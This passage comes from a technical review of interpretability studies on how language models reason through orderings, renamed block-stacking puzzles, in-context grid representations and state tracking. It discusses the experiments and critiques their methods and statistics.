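However, Singh's results come from the point in training when the networks did best on distant pairs, and both the line and the accuracy deteriorated afterwards. The end items also lay further out than equal spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to their having only one neighbour, but the derivation already accounts for that and still gives equal gaps. So the theory is better at explaining why a line is an efficient solution than at explaining the lines these networks formed.

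### Ranks in pretrained language models

In pretrained models, the evidence for ranks is less direct. Geerts and colleagues gave Gemma, Gemini and GPT-5 models comparisons among 20 items and had them answer yes or no without writing steps. Some prompts told the model to imagine the items on a number line, others on a circle. Every model except the smallest Gemma did better with the number line, especially when the comparisons contradicted real sizes. The line prompt may have helped the models form ranks, or the circle prompt may have made the task harder, since a circle that runs "from smallest to largest" is a confusing instruction. The researchers didn't examine the hidden states, so they couldn't rule out the second explanation.

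Singh examined hidden states in Qwen2.5 1.5B but did not ask the model to compare anything. The model read digits, months and words for size one at a time. The order of the digits correlated at about 0.81 with one of the main axes of variation, and the order of the months at 0.41. Singh argues that the months fit a line poorly because the year is a cycle, but with twelve months and several axes to choose from, 0.41 could also be chance. The directions that best predicted rank in the three sets were nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence that the model has no general axis for order, because directions estimated from about ten items in a high-dimensional space tend to look perpendicular anyway.

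### Nine items and an inserted chain of thought

Neither of those studies had models write out comparisons. Russin and colleagues did, in small transformers, people and pretrained language models. Their small transformers had four layers. Each prompt ordered nine items, from A at the top to I at the bottom, in eight statements about neighbours. The statements came in random order, with either item first, and the questions never involved A or I. In letters, one of their examples reads:

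I<H, C>D, B<A, F>G, E<D, H<G, C<B, F<E | D ? B

The question also appeared before the statements, so the hidden states at the statements could already depend on it, which they couldn't in the family puzzle. In training, the researchers inserted a chain of thought before the answer:

C>D, C<B, so D<B

A simple procedure produced these chains. It starts from D, takes the earliest statement that mentions D, and moves to the other item in that statement. It then follows the other statement about each new item. Here "C>D" comes before "E<D", so the chain goes towards B and reaches it in two steps. If "E<D" had come first, the chain would have gone away from B: E<D, F<E, F>G, H<G, I<H. It would have ended at I without reaching B, which means B must be on the other side of D, so the answer would still be D<B. Averaged over both directions, a chain at distance d takes (8 + d)/4 steps, from 2.5 at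 distance 2 to 3.5 at distance 6.

Each written step copies a statement from the prompt, and none states a new relation between distant items. The chain never changes direction, so its last statement shows which way it is going. The network can answer using only this direction and whether the chain has reached B. The steps record how far the search has progressed, as they did in the two-layer network that completed implications link by link.

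After learning this procedure on many orderings, the networks trained on one fixed order of seven items, answering questions about neighbouring items directly. When tested on these familiar items with no useful statements in the prompt, they were more accurate on pairs that were further apart in the order. When the prompt gave the order of new items and the networks could write out steps, they were less accurate on pairs that were further apart and needed more steps to compare them.

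This reversal comes partly from the experiment's design. The researchers trained the networks to write a procedure that takes longer for distant pairs, then averaged the results over limits of one to five steps, which cut some chains short. In a more informative variation, other networks learned to write the relation inferred so far, such as "D<B", instead of copying statements. These networks needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs than for close ones. Russin and colleagues suspect that they had found a shortcut to distant relations. If so, the networks' text could look like a chain of deductions even though they were working out the order some other way.

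The method a network learned also depended on how often the same order came up in training. With 100 orderings, networks that saw mostly one or two of them became good at answering from memory, while networks that saw them all about equally often became good at using new statements. Between these extremes, the same network could do both. This fits the tradeoff between the methods, since working out ranks is useful only if the order recurs, whereas chaining takes more work per question but works for any order. The tradeoff may also explain why language models don't rely on just one method, as their training text contains both fixed orders, like the sizes of countries, and temporary ones, like the heights of characters in a story.

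### People on the same problems

Forty people learned how some aliens ranked seven pictured objects by getting feedback on neighbouring pairs. They then answered questions about those objects from memory, and about new objects with all the comparisons on screen. When two objects were further apart in the ranking, people were more accurate if the objects were familiar and less accurate if they were new. Typical response times for new objects increased from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, but stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for familiar objects.

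Of the 40 people, 39 responded more slowly with distance on new objects, but only 22 showed both predicted patterns in accuracy. In a second experiment, 99 other people read eight statements about the weights of nine animals. Distant pairs were easier when the statements matched the animals' real weights, but were harder and took longer to answer when the researchers had shuffled the order. People therefore seem to use stored ranks even with written comparisons in front of them, as long as the two agree.

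### Language models with and without written comparisons

Russin and colleagues also tested 22 openly available language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, without training them on the task. Each ordering had eleven items, and the questions covered the middle seven. For familiar orderings, such as countries by population, the prompt contained no comparisons. For new orderings, it listed ten comparisons of people's heights, such as "Bob > Mike", in random order.

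The models first answered without writing any steps. In 15 of the 18 models that knew the familiar orders well enough to include, accuracy rose with distance for familiar items and fell for new ones. A fall with distance therefore can't be a sign of written reasoning. The models may have joined a few links across their layers, or they may have done little more than look up neighbours. A network that gets every neighbouring pair right and guesses on the rest, like the copying network that Geerts and colleagues trained, would also show a fall.

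The researchers then let the models write up to 1,024 tokens, cut the text off at various lengths, and added "Therefore the answer is:". The models did better on new orders when they wrote steps. In 18 of 19 models, they needed more text to get close to their best accuracy on new orders than on familiar ones, and the amount grew with the distance between items. A model that started by writing out the full ranking would need about as much text for neighbours as for distant pairs, so the growth is evidence for chaining. Steady growth would be stronger evidence, because this measure would also count a single jump between neighbours and all other pairs as growth.

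Written steps also made the models rely more on the prompt and less on what they had learned in training. In some prompts, the comparisons reversed the real order, such as by putting Kansas above Texas in population, and the models were told to use only the comparisons given. In 81 of the 110 combinations of model and item type, direct answers were more accurate with true comparisons than with reversed ones. Models that knew the real order better did worse on the reversed one. Writing more improved accuracy on reversed orders in 98 of the 110 combinations. Similarly, the small transformers mostly gave the answer they had learned in training when they wrote no steps, and switched to the order in the prompt when they wrote enough of them.

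### Erasing ranks and removing heads

The researchers interfered with each method in turn to test whether the two depend on different parts of a network. For ranks, they found the direction in the hidden states that best tracked an item's place in a familiar order. They set every item's position along that direction to the average at every layer, both in the prompt and in the written steps. For chaining, they found the attention heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons in the prompt during the written steps, and replaced those heads' outputs with averages.

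In the small transformers, erasing the rank direction made direct answers about familiar items much worse and removed the bias towards the old order on reversed prompts. Accuracy after written steps barely changed. Reversing the direction pushed direct answers below chance, which random damage wouldn't do. Removing two of the 32 heads sharply reduced accuracy after written steps but didn't affect direct answers about familiar items. The heads seem less special in another set of networks, where removing two random heads harmed written reasoning about as much.

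The researchers ran these tests on only one pretrained model, Qwen3 32B. Erasing the ranks of US states by population made the model's direct answers worse but not its answers after written steps. Removing 32 of its 4,096 attention heads lowered accuracy after written steps and had little effect on direct answers from memory. Each of these accuracies comes from 90 questions, so it could be off by about ten percentage points. Removing 16 heads impaired reasoning about states but not about countries or cities.

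This is good evidence that written comparisons let a model answer without the ranks it learned in training, but it doesn't show that the model reasons without any ranks. Qwen3 could build a new ranking from the prompt and its own steps, along a different direction from the one the researchers erased. If each kind of order has its own axis, as Singh's results suggest, erasing population would leave a new axis for height intact. Russin and colleagues measured how writing changes the answers and which parts of the network those answers depend on, but not whether an item's hidden states come to encode a new rank as the comparisons accumulate. A probe could test this by predicting each person's place in a new order from the hidden states at successive mentions of their name, with a control text of the same length that compares other people.

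### Deep and broad problems

Written steps helped in all of these orderings, but they can also make answers worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) relate this to a task's depth, which is the number of steps a problem takes, and its breadth, which is the number of different problems of a given size.

Researchers fine-tuned pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to judge whether statements in propositional logic were true. Some models answered directly, and others first wrote a formal proof. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad sets of statements, but models that answered directly did better on the two narrow sets. The largest gap was 50 percentage points, in a 7-billion-parameter model on the deepest set, which concerned fitting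 pigeons into too few holes. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, but on deep problems they often failed to finish the proof and so gave no answer.

Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a one-layer transformer trained from scratch on a branching version of transitive inference. The items formed B separate chains of equal length. The network had to judge whether one item led to another, either directly or after listing the other items in the second item's chain. It was trained on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested on more distant ones. As the number of chains grew, test accuracy fell roughly as 1/B² for direct answers but stayed level when the network wrote lists. Longer chains favoured direct answers. Doubling the network's width let it learn chains twice as long when it answered directly, but only about 1.4 times as long when it wrote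 lists. Attention averages over the listed items, so the one relevant item carries less weight as the list grows.

But this network faced an easier problem than ordering. Whenever the right answer was no, the two items came from different chains, so the network only had to detect whether they shared a chain, not which came first. The prompt also contained no comparisons, so the network relied on lists it had memorized. It is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of long lists than about how a model chains relations.

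The harm from depth is compatible with the finding that distant pairs need more written steps, because Russin and colleagues trained their small transformers on chains for every distance they later tested, whereas Tong and colleagues tested theirs on problems longer than any in training. The fine-tuned language models had also learned from ready-made proofs produced by a single search procedure. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write shorter proofs or to stop in time, but Tong and colleagues didn't use it, so that every model would get the same steps.

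## How renamed actions gain new meanings during block-stacking puzzles

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model encodes the names of actions from one mention to the next, which none of the ordering experiments did for any item. They gave QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, puzzles in which familiar words had unfamiliar meanings, and collected its hidden states at those words over thousands of tokens of written reasoning. The hidden states in the prompt can't change as the model reasons, so any new meaning has to show up at later mentions.

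### Blocksworld and its renamed version

Blocksworld is a long-standing test of planning in which a solver moves blocks one at a time into a goal arrangement. Relations and properties describe the blocks at each moment. For example, on(x, y) means that block x is directly on top of block y, and a block is clear if nothing is on top of it. Every action has conditions and effects. The solver can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and the block is clear and on the table. Afterwards, the hand holds the block.

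Suppose that C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is a tower with B on A and A on C. The solver has to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack it on C, pick up B and stack it on A. The relation on(C, A) holds only until the first move, so a plan that is valid at the start can fail a few steps later.

Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and others released in 2023, keeps the rules but replaces the words:

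| Ordinary term | Replacement |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| x is on y | x craves y |
| x is clear | province x |
| x is on the table | planet x |
| the hand is holding x | pain x |
| the hand is empty | harmony |

In the renamed puzzle, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and produces pain. The ordinary meaning of "attack" doesn't help, so a solver has to define the action by the relations it requires and changes. This gives the action a role that doesn't depend on its name, like a position in a stored family tree.

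QwQ-32B solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles with four blocks, but only about a third of the same puzzles with these replacements (the paper gives both 33% and 35%). Its average reasoning length rose from 3,633 to 16,186 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without this reasoning training, fell from 38% to zero. Training for reasoning doesn't account for every difference between models, though. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 18% of the renamed puzzles, while two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 solved 8% and 10%.

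Newer models lose a smaller share of their accuracy when the names change. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 205 tasks from several planning domains with ordinary names and 152 with obscured ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with obscured ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning tokens when the names were obscured.

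### Fifteen sets of names

Kharlapenko and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to invent more namings, bringing the total for the main experiments to 15. With all but one of these, QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% with gardening words ("plant", "harvest", "nurture", "prune") to 48% with "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". The exception used random strings, such as "tltezi" for "pick up", and reached 65%. The model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, usually within about 2,000 tokens. The researchers left this naming out of their later analyses.

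They argue that the model finds it harder to abandon the old meanings when the words belong together. The gardening words fit this explanation, as do legal terms, with which the model solved 14% of the puzzles. Five extra namings make the explanation less convincing. Cooking terms form an equally coherent set, but the model solved 27% of the puzzles with them, slightly above the 25% average for the fourteen main namings without the random strings. With invented words such as "flixate", it solved 29%. If unwanted meanings were the main obstacle, invented words should have been much easier. Most of the difficulty probably comes from learning the rules without help from familiar words.

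### A vector for each action

To follow the meaning of "attack", the researchers found each mention of it in a window of 100 tokens (an appendix gives 200) and averaged the hidden states there, including the state at the token just before each mention. They pooled mentions from many solutions and repeated this every 200 tokens. Let r(a, N) be the resulting vector for action a under naming N. They then centred it and averaged across namings:

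c(a, N) = r(a, N) − mean of r(b, N) over all actions b

m(a) = mean of c(a, N) over all namings N

Centring removes what the actions have in common, such as being verbs in a puzzle about objects. Averaging across namings should remove what is specific to each word.

An example with two actions and vectors of two numbers shows why. In one naming, suppose that "attack" (pick up) has the vector (6, 5) and "succumb" (put down) has (2, 1). Their mean is (4, 3), so centring gives (2, 2) and (−2, −2). In another, "illuminate" (pick up) has (7, 1) and "silence" (put down) has (3, 5). Their mean is (5, 3), which leaves (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Averaging the two namings gives

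m(pick up) = (2, 0) and m(put down) = (−2, 0)

The first number is the same for both words that mean "pick up", so it remains. The second number came from the words and has cancelled out.

When the names are real words, averaging only partly cancels what each word adds. If these additions were unrelated to one another, averaging over fourteen namings would shrink them by a factor of about √14, or 3.7.

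Averaging across namings would preserve anything else they share along with the meaning. Each naming only swaps words, so every prompt lists the actions in the same order, and m(pick up) might encode "the first action listed". The replacement words are also somewhat related to the actions. In different namings, "stack" and "unstack" become "reinforce" and "collapse", "encrypt" and "decode", "interweave" and "liberate", and "fold" and "unravel". The average for "unstack" could therefore retain the ordinary sense of undoing something. But the list order and the dictionary meanings are available to the model from the start, so neither would easily explain a similarity that grows as the model generates text.

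### Convergence over the first 7,000 tokens

The researchers measured this growth with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the centred vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" have a similarity of 0. If the shared part grew from 2 to 6 while the part that comes from the words stayed the same, the vectors would become (6, 2) and (6, −2), and their similarity would rise to (36 − 4)/40 = 0.8.

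For the main comparison, the researchers took vectors from the "attack" naming after 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens and compared them with vectors from the other namings at every stage. The similarity between words for the same action rose substantially and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens for all but the 2,000-token "attack" vectors, and it was always higher than the similarity between words for different actions. When plotted, vectors from deeper layers formed a cluster for each action, whatever its name, and the clusters became clearly separate around layers 20 to 30. Three other models from different developers, trained to follow instructions or reason, converged at a similar pace.

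Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that each vector grew less similar to the averages for other actions, until the similarities were negative. They conclude that the model actively separates the actions. However, the drop in similarity follows largely from the centring. The centred vectors add up to zero, so if one moves closer to its own average, it must on the whole move away from the others. With four actions and averages of equal length, if a vector has a similarity of 0.6 to its own average, the other three similarities must average −0.2.

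At the start of the model's solutions to ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, the vectors for the action names had almost no similarity to the averages from the renamed puzzles, but they became much more similar as the solutions went on. Both "attack" and "pick up" seem to acquire a meaning specific to the puzzle during the solution, so "attack" doesn't simply take on the everyday meaning of "pick up".

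The model's output also changes at about the same time. Up to around 7,000 tokens, it mostly examines individual actions, and then it begins to build sequences of them. In these sequences, "overcome" (stack) often follows "attack" (pick up), because the solver must pick up a block before stacking it. The hidden states at "overcome" may therefore converge across namings because the model has understood the action, or because the word now appears in similar surroundings under every naming, and similarity alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

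In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 puzzles in which a model must infer from three examples how to transform a coloured grid. Reasoning models' hidden states showed a related pattern, grouping the puzzles by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the rules differed considerably. This makes it more plausible that models encode an operation separately from a puzzle's details, but the researchers compared different tasks rather than different names for one action.

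### Injecting late vectors early

If the later vectors contain useful knowledge of the rules, giving them to the model sooner should help. The researchers collected vectors at 7,000 tokens from 40 puzzles the model had solved. They then took the first 2,500 tokens of its solutions to 100 other puzzles and edited the hidden states at every mention of an action or predicate (a relation or property such as "craves") in the last 1,000 of those tokens. With h as the original state and v as the collected vector, the new state was

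h′ = (2/3)h + (1/3)v

rescaled to the length of h. From there the model wrote freely, so the results give the total effect.

The table shows the average change in accuracy over fourteen namings, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Edited layer | Vectors from the same naming | Vectors averaged across namings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 (0.84) | +1.79 (0.97) |
| 30 | +0.64 (1.29) | +1.36 (1.20) |
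| 40 | +0.57 (0.92) | +1.43 (0.64) |
| 50 | +0.36 (1.01) | +0.93 (0.61) |

Random vectors at layer 20 changed accuracy by −0.36 points (1.08). At every layer, the averaged vectors did better than those from a single naming, as expected if averaging removes misleading traces of the words.

These gains amount to one or two more solved puzzles per hundred, and the statistical evidence for them is weak. Both results at layer 20 and the averaged result at layer 40 passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but the tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for improvement. The smallest p-value was 0.021, so none of the eight results would pass a standard correction for running eight tests, which would require about 0.006.

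The paper also reports an improvement from 33% to 43% for the "attack" naming. The 43% is the best result from four layers, for a naming that responded unusually well. Accuracy on 100 puzzles has a standard error of roughly four or five points, so the best of four results will tend to show a gain even if the edit does nothing. With the legal terms, vectors from the same naming never improved accuracy.

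### What the control vectors did

In layers up to about 10, even random vectors improved accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the ordinary meanings of the words, which would otherwise mislead the model. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a gain in these layers does not show whether the injected vector contains knowledge of the puzzle.

As a stricter control, the researchers shuffled the vectors, so that "attack" might receive the vector for "overcome". Each shuffled vector was as natural as the correct one but belonged to a different action. Shuffled vectors helped in the first few layers but harmed performance between about layers 5 and 20, as expected if the model had begun to rely on the roles there. From layer 30 onwards, they helped about as much as the correct vectors.

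This weakens the result at layer 40, because if "attack" benefits equally from the vector for "stack", the gain can't come from information about picking things up. The researchers propose that the vectors for all actions share some structure. But centring had already subtracted whatever all the actions shared, so only partial overlaps could remain, such as the one they found between "stack" and "unstack". They tested the shuffled vectors on fewer layers and namings, and the late gains varied between namings, so the pattern may not be reliable.

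Another possibility is that the edit raised accuracy by making the model finish sooner, without improving its grasp of the rules. The researchers cut solutions off at 24,576 tokens, not far beyond the average length of 16,186. Reporting how many solutions reached the limit with and without the edit would show whether this matters.

### Replacement and subtraction

In the second test, the researchers replaced the hidden states at every mention of an action or predicate between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, in all layers up to a chosen one. Each replacement was the vector common to all actions (or predicates) plus 10 or 20 times the average m(a) for the correct action or predicate. The model did better with these vectors than with shuffled ones at both scales, so it matters which vector goes with which action.

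Which vector replaces each action seems to matter only moderately. The researchers note that accuracy remained reasonable even when a single vector replaced all the actions. The model could still read the rules in the prompt and the actions' names in the text outside the window, and may have recovered the actions' roles from there. The test therefore supports the claim that the averaged vectors carry information the model can use, but not that they can replace everything the model knows about an action.

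In the third test, the researchers subtracted an action's vector, taken at 4,000 tokens, from its mentions between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. Subtracting the right vector lowered accuracy more than subtracting a shuffled one, by 2.3 points when they edited layers 10 to 20 and by 2.9 points when they edited layers 10 to 30, each with an uncertainty of about one point. This is better evidence than the injections because both subtractions damage the hidden states, but only subtracting the right vector removes the action's own role. The test also covers the layers where shuffled injections did harm.

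Together, the tests make it likely that the later vectors help solve the puzzle. The effects are only one to three points, though, while renaming the actions lowers QwQ's score by about 60. The vectors may matter more than these effects suggest, because each edit covers at most 2,000 tokens of a much longer solution, but the tests leave most of the model's success unexplained.

### The base model reads the same text

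Reasoning training might have taught QwQ to adapt its representations in this way. To test this, the researchers ran QwQ's written solutions through its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the two models' vectors on the same text. The base model's vectors converged across namings much as QwQ's did, but slightly more slowly. They also became about as similar to the vectors from ordinary Blocksworld as QwQ's did.

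So reasoning training doesn't create the adaptation. But on its own, the base model wrote about 1,400 tokens on average and solved none of the renamed puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that any large language model adapts its representations this way when it reads suitable text, and that reasoning training makes the model write that text.

Longer outputs can't fully explain why QwQ does better. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs wrote 8,500 and 10,600 tokens on average, which is past the point where convergence levels off. The researchers examined the smaller model and found the usual convergence, but it solved only 8% of the puzzles. A model can evidently form similar vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" and still fail to build a valid plan. QwQ may be better at using the vectors, searching through possible plans, or noticing its mistakes.

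The comparison with the base model uses the same text for both models and compares only their vectors, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers tried to steer the base model, but it broke down over such long texts. A shorter test would be to stop both models after the same 7,000 tokens and ask whether a given block can be attacked, and what would be true afterwards. If the base model answered as well as QwQ, both would have learned the rules equally well, and the difference would lie in planning. If it answered worse, reasoning training would also have improved how the model uses the information it encodes.

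QwQ's text may also do much of the work directly. If it contains a sentence like "attack removes harmony and adds pain", any competent reader of that sentence could encode the role at the next "attack". (Whether such content or merely the extra computation drives changes in hidden states is a question for experiments on the structure of arguments.)

### Words on a grid

The method of averaging states over a moving window comes from *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations") by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk moved from each word to one of its neighbours, and Llama 3.1 8B read the resulting list of words. The model had to predict a valid next word without seeing the grid, and it wrote no reasoning.

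After several hundred words, the model put most of its probability on valid neighbours. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main axes of variation. As the list grew, the plot came to look like the grid. Another experiment used the days of the week, linked in a new circular order. The model learned to predict according to the new order, but the usual order still dominated the two main axes, and the new one appeared on the next two. A new arrangement can therefore exist alongside an old one.

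To measure the fit between the states and the grid, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where the sum covers all pairs of words i and j that are neighbours on the grid, and h(i) is the average state for word i. Take three words in a row, linked as apple–bird–sand. If their states lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If "bird" and "sand" trade places, it is 4 + 1 = 5. The energy fell as the model read more, and it reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid and then uses them to predict.

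Llama might just be copying words it had seen. To test this, its accuracy was compared with that of an ideal copier, which needs to see a word only once (or, in another version, twice). Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, unlike that of either version of the copier. But the comparison rules out only a copier that works perfectly from the start, and real attention heads may need several examples before they copy reliably.

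### Copying as an alternative

The main objection comes from Arditi (2026), who reproduced the grid result in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* and proposed that the model solves the task with the induction heads familiar from rule puzzles. These heads copy whatever followed the current word earlier in the walk, which is always one of its neighbours on the grid.

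Setting the outputs of the 32 strongest induction heads to zero lowered accuracy from about 90% to 40%. Zeroing 32 heads that copy information from the previous token lowered it to about 30%, while zeroing 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The plotted grid was still visible without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads.

Arditi explains this with simple arithmetic. A previous-token head adds something from the preceding word to each word's state, and in a walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. The average state for "apple" therefore includes a mixture of its neighbours, which pulls the states of neighbouring words together. When Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, the grid appeared in the plot after one round, without any learning or understanding. The explanation is incomplete because these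 heads are active from the first word, but the grid becomes visible only much later.

Two replies argue that the arrangement isn't just a by-product. In an informal replication, Ransome (2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) removed the three directions that best captured the grid, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect. But the directions that capture the grid also help to identify individual words, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the grid arrangement itself.

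In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. They added the average difference between the two kinds of walk to the hidden states in a ring walk, which moved the model's predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. Random and shuffled vectors had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model has some representation of which structure applies. Their patching result is less decisive. Patching in a state from a grid walk also raised the model's predictions for grid links missing from the ring prompt. They take this as evidence against local copying, but the model had almost certainly seen those links in the grid walk, so the state could have carried an answer that the model copied there. They conclude that the model probably both copies and infers structure.

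A language model may make little use of even a well-organised representation. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) replicated the grid-like states in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. They then added examples that paired each word with the word two steps below it and asked the models to continue the pattern. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was only about 40%, although some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. The models' states for the words were also less grid-like in the added examples than in the walk. Leading reasoning models, which wrote out their steps, did better on this kind of task but still failed often.

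Arditi's explanation doesn't apply to QwQ unchanged, because the words around an action in the renamed puzzles differ between namings. Mixing information from "attack" into the state at one "overcome", and from "illuminate" into the state at one "distill", wouldn't by itself make the two states alike. The parts of the text that stay the same could, such as "Block C", "the goal" and the order in which actions tend to follow one another. The shuffled controls in the middle layers suggest that the vectors distinguish the actions in a way the model uses, but they don't show whether that distinction is based on the actions' conditions and effects or on the text that usually surrounds them.

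An experiment could separate the two by changing the rules while keeping the text as similar as possible. One version of the prompt would list the actions in a different order. Another would swap the conditions of "attack" and "succumb", followed by a solution written for the original rules. If the vectors for "attack" still moved towards m(pick up), they would depend on the surrounding text. If they moved towards m(put down), the model would be inferring the action's role from the stated relations, even though the solution contradicts them.

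## Tracking changing facts in text and in hidden states

In the block-stacking puzzles, C is on A only until the first move. A model that follows a story or runs a program also has to keep track of relations that are only temporarily true. Researchers call this state tracking, where the state is everything that is true at a given moment. The hidden states of earlier tokens stay fixed, so the model can still read a relation from them after it stops being true, and needs some way to avoid using it.

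### A key in three boxes

Suppose box 1 holds a key, box 2 a coin and box 3 a ring. A prompt then gives three moves, each swapping the contents of two boxes.

| Move | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | key | coin | ring |
| Exchange 1 and 3 | ring | coin | key |
| Exchange 1 and 2 | coin | ring | key |
| Exchange 2 and 3 | coin | key | ring |

The key ends up in box 2. A model could work out each row as it reads the move and keep the result in the hidden states at that move. It could instead store the moves separately and combine them when asked, as models mostly seem to do with family links. It could also write the rows out in its chain of thought.

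The wording of the moves matters. If the last move were "Move the key from box 3 to box 2", the model could find the key from that sentence alone. "Exchange 2 and 3" doesn't mention the key, so its effect on the key depends on everything before it.

### Combining moves without written steps

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to predict the order of the objects after each rearrangement. They did not receive their earlier predictions as input, so they had no written steps to build on.

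Li and colleagues found that the models combined neighbouring moves into larger ones. They found no sign of models updating the order one move at a time, which would take about as many layers as moves. In the example, the second and third exchanges together send the contents of box 1 to box 3, box 2 to box 1, and box 3 to box 2. Applying this combined move to "ring, coin, key" gives "coin, key, ring" in one step. If every layer doubles the number of moves covered, a hidden state after layer l covers the latest 2^l moves, and seven layers are enough for 100 moves, since 2⁷ = 128. In the intermediate layers, the hidden states of such a model represent combined moves, which don't by themselves give the location of the key.

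Other models first worked out whether the total number of exchanges was odd or even, a shortcut that rules out half of the possible orders. The three boxes allow six orders, and an odd number of exchanges leaves "coin, key, ring", "ring, coin, key" and "key, ring, coin". The key is in a different box in each, so the shortcut alone doesn't help to find it. These models then combined moves to work out which of the remaining orders was correct.

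To tell the methods apart, the researchers changed the first move, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time, from the start of the sequence up to some position. Recovering the original answer required restoring exponentially longer stretches in deeper layers, as expected if each layer combines larger groups of moves. Probe results were consistent with this. In the models that used the shortcut, a probe could distinguish odd from even rearrangements even in early layers, and some attention heads picked out the odd ones.

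GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, and changing only the order of the training examples could change which one a model learned. Models that combined moves without the shortcut generally handled longer sequences better. Li and colleagues caution that their tests could not prove that a model uses a particular algorithm, and they leave open whether models use either method for situations described in ordinary language.

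### Gathering the facts once a box is queried

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied that question in CodeLlama 13B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the". The models had to name the contents immediately.

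If a model keeps track of what is in every box as it reads, its hidden states should encode where every object is, whichever box the prompt asks about. Tang and colleagues tested this by training probes on the last token's hidden state. In CodeLlama, probes that predicted the location of each mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

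This comparison is a slightly unfair test of continuous updating, because a model that tracked all seven boxes elsewhere in the prompt would not need to copy everything to a token where it needs only one. There is stronger evidence against continuous updating: probes on the instructions also failed to find the updated contents of the boxes those instructions affected. The model could still do some of the work while reading, since the probes tested for the contents of boxes and could have missed combined moves like those Li and colleagues found.

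Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel after identifying which box the question is about. The model didn't seem to go through the instructions one by one across its layers, because a box's contents before the last instruction didn't become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They suspect that the models can gather the facts in parallel because each instruction names the object it affects.

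CodeLlama processes an instruction that adds an object much as it processes the initial description. Some attention heads in early layers link the object to its box number. When the question repeats that number, heads in the middle layers locate the earlier mention and pass on the object's position in the order of the text, and later heads retrieve the object.

Removal is cruder. The model marks the name of the removed object, then suppresses that name whichever box the question is about. Erasing the mark at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, while erasing similar information at the box number had no effect. This predicts mistakes that the original test set would never reveal, because each of its objects was in only one box:

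| Test | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Remove a pill from one of two boxes that hold one | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The percentages show how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer. The first test is the least convincing because a person might also assume that the instruction gave the wrong box number, and the second is less ambiguous. In the third, the larger model almost never failed, so it must be able to tell that the peach came back after its removal. Erasing the mark at the single layer where this worked best corrected 59–74% of the mistakes in the first two tests, but only 24% of CodeLlama's mistakes in the third, where the model also has to put the instructions in order.

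Tang and colleagues also found that the information at the box number about an object's status became harder to read as the number of instructions grew. They suggest that writing down intermediate states might help because it would shorten the stretch over which the model has to preserve this information, but they didn't test the idea.

### Iteration heads and one written state per move

A model that has written "ring, coin, key" after the first exchange no longer needs the starting arrangement. It can work out the next row from that text and the second exchange:

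s(t) = F(s(t − 1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the move at step t, s(t) is the state after that move, and F is the rule for applying a move. Each step needs only the latest state and the next move.

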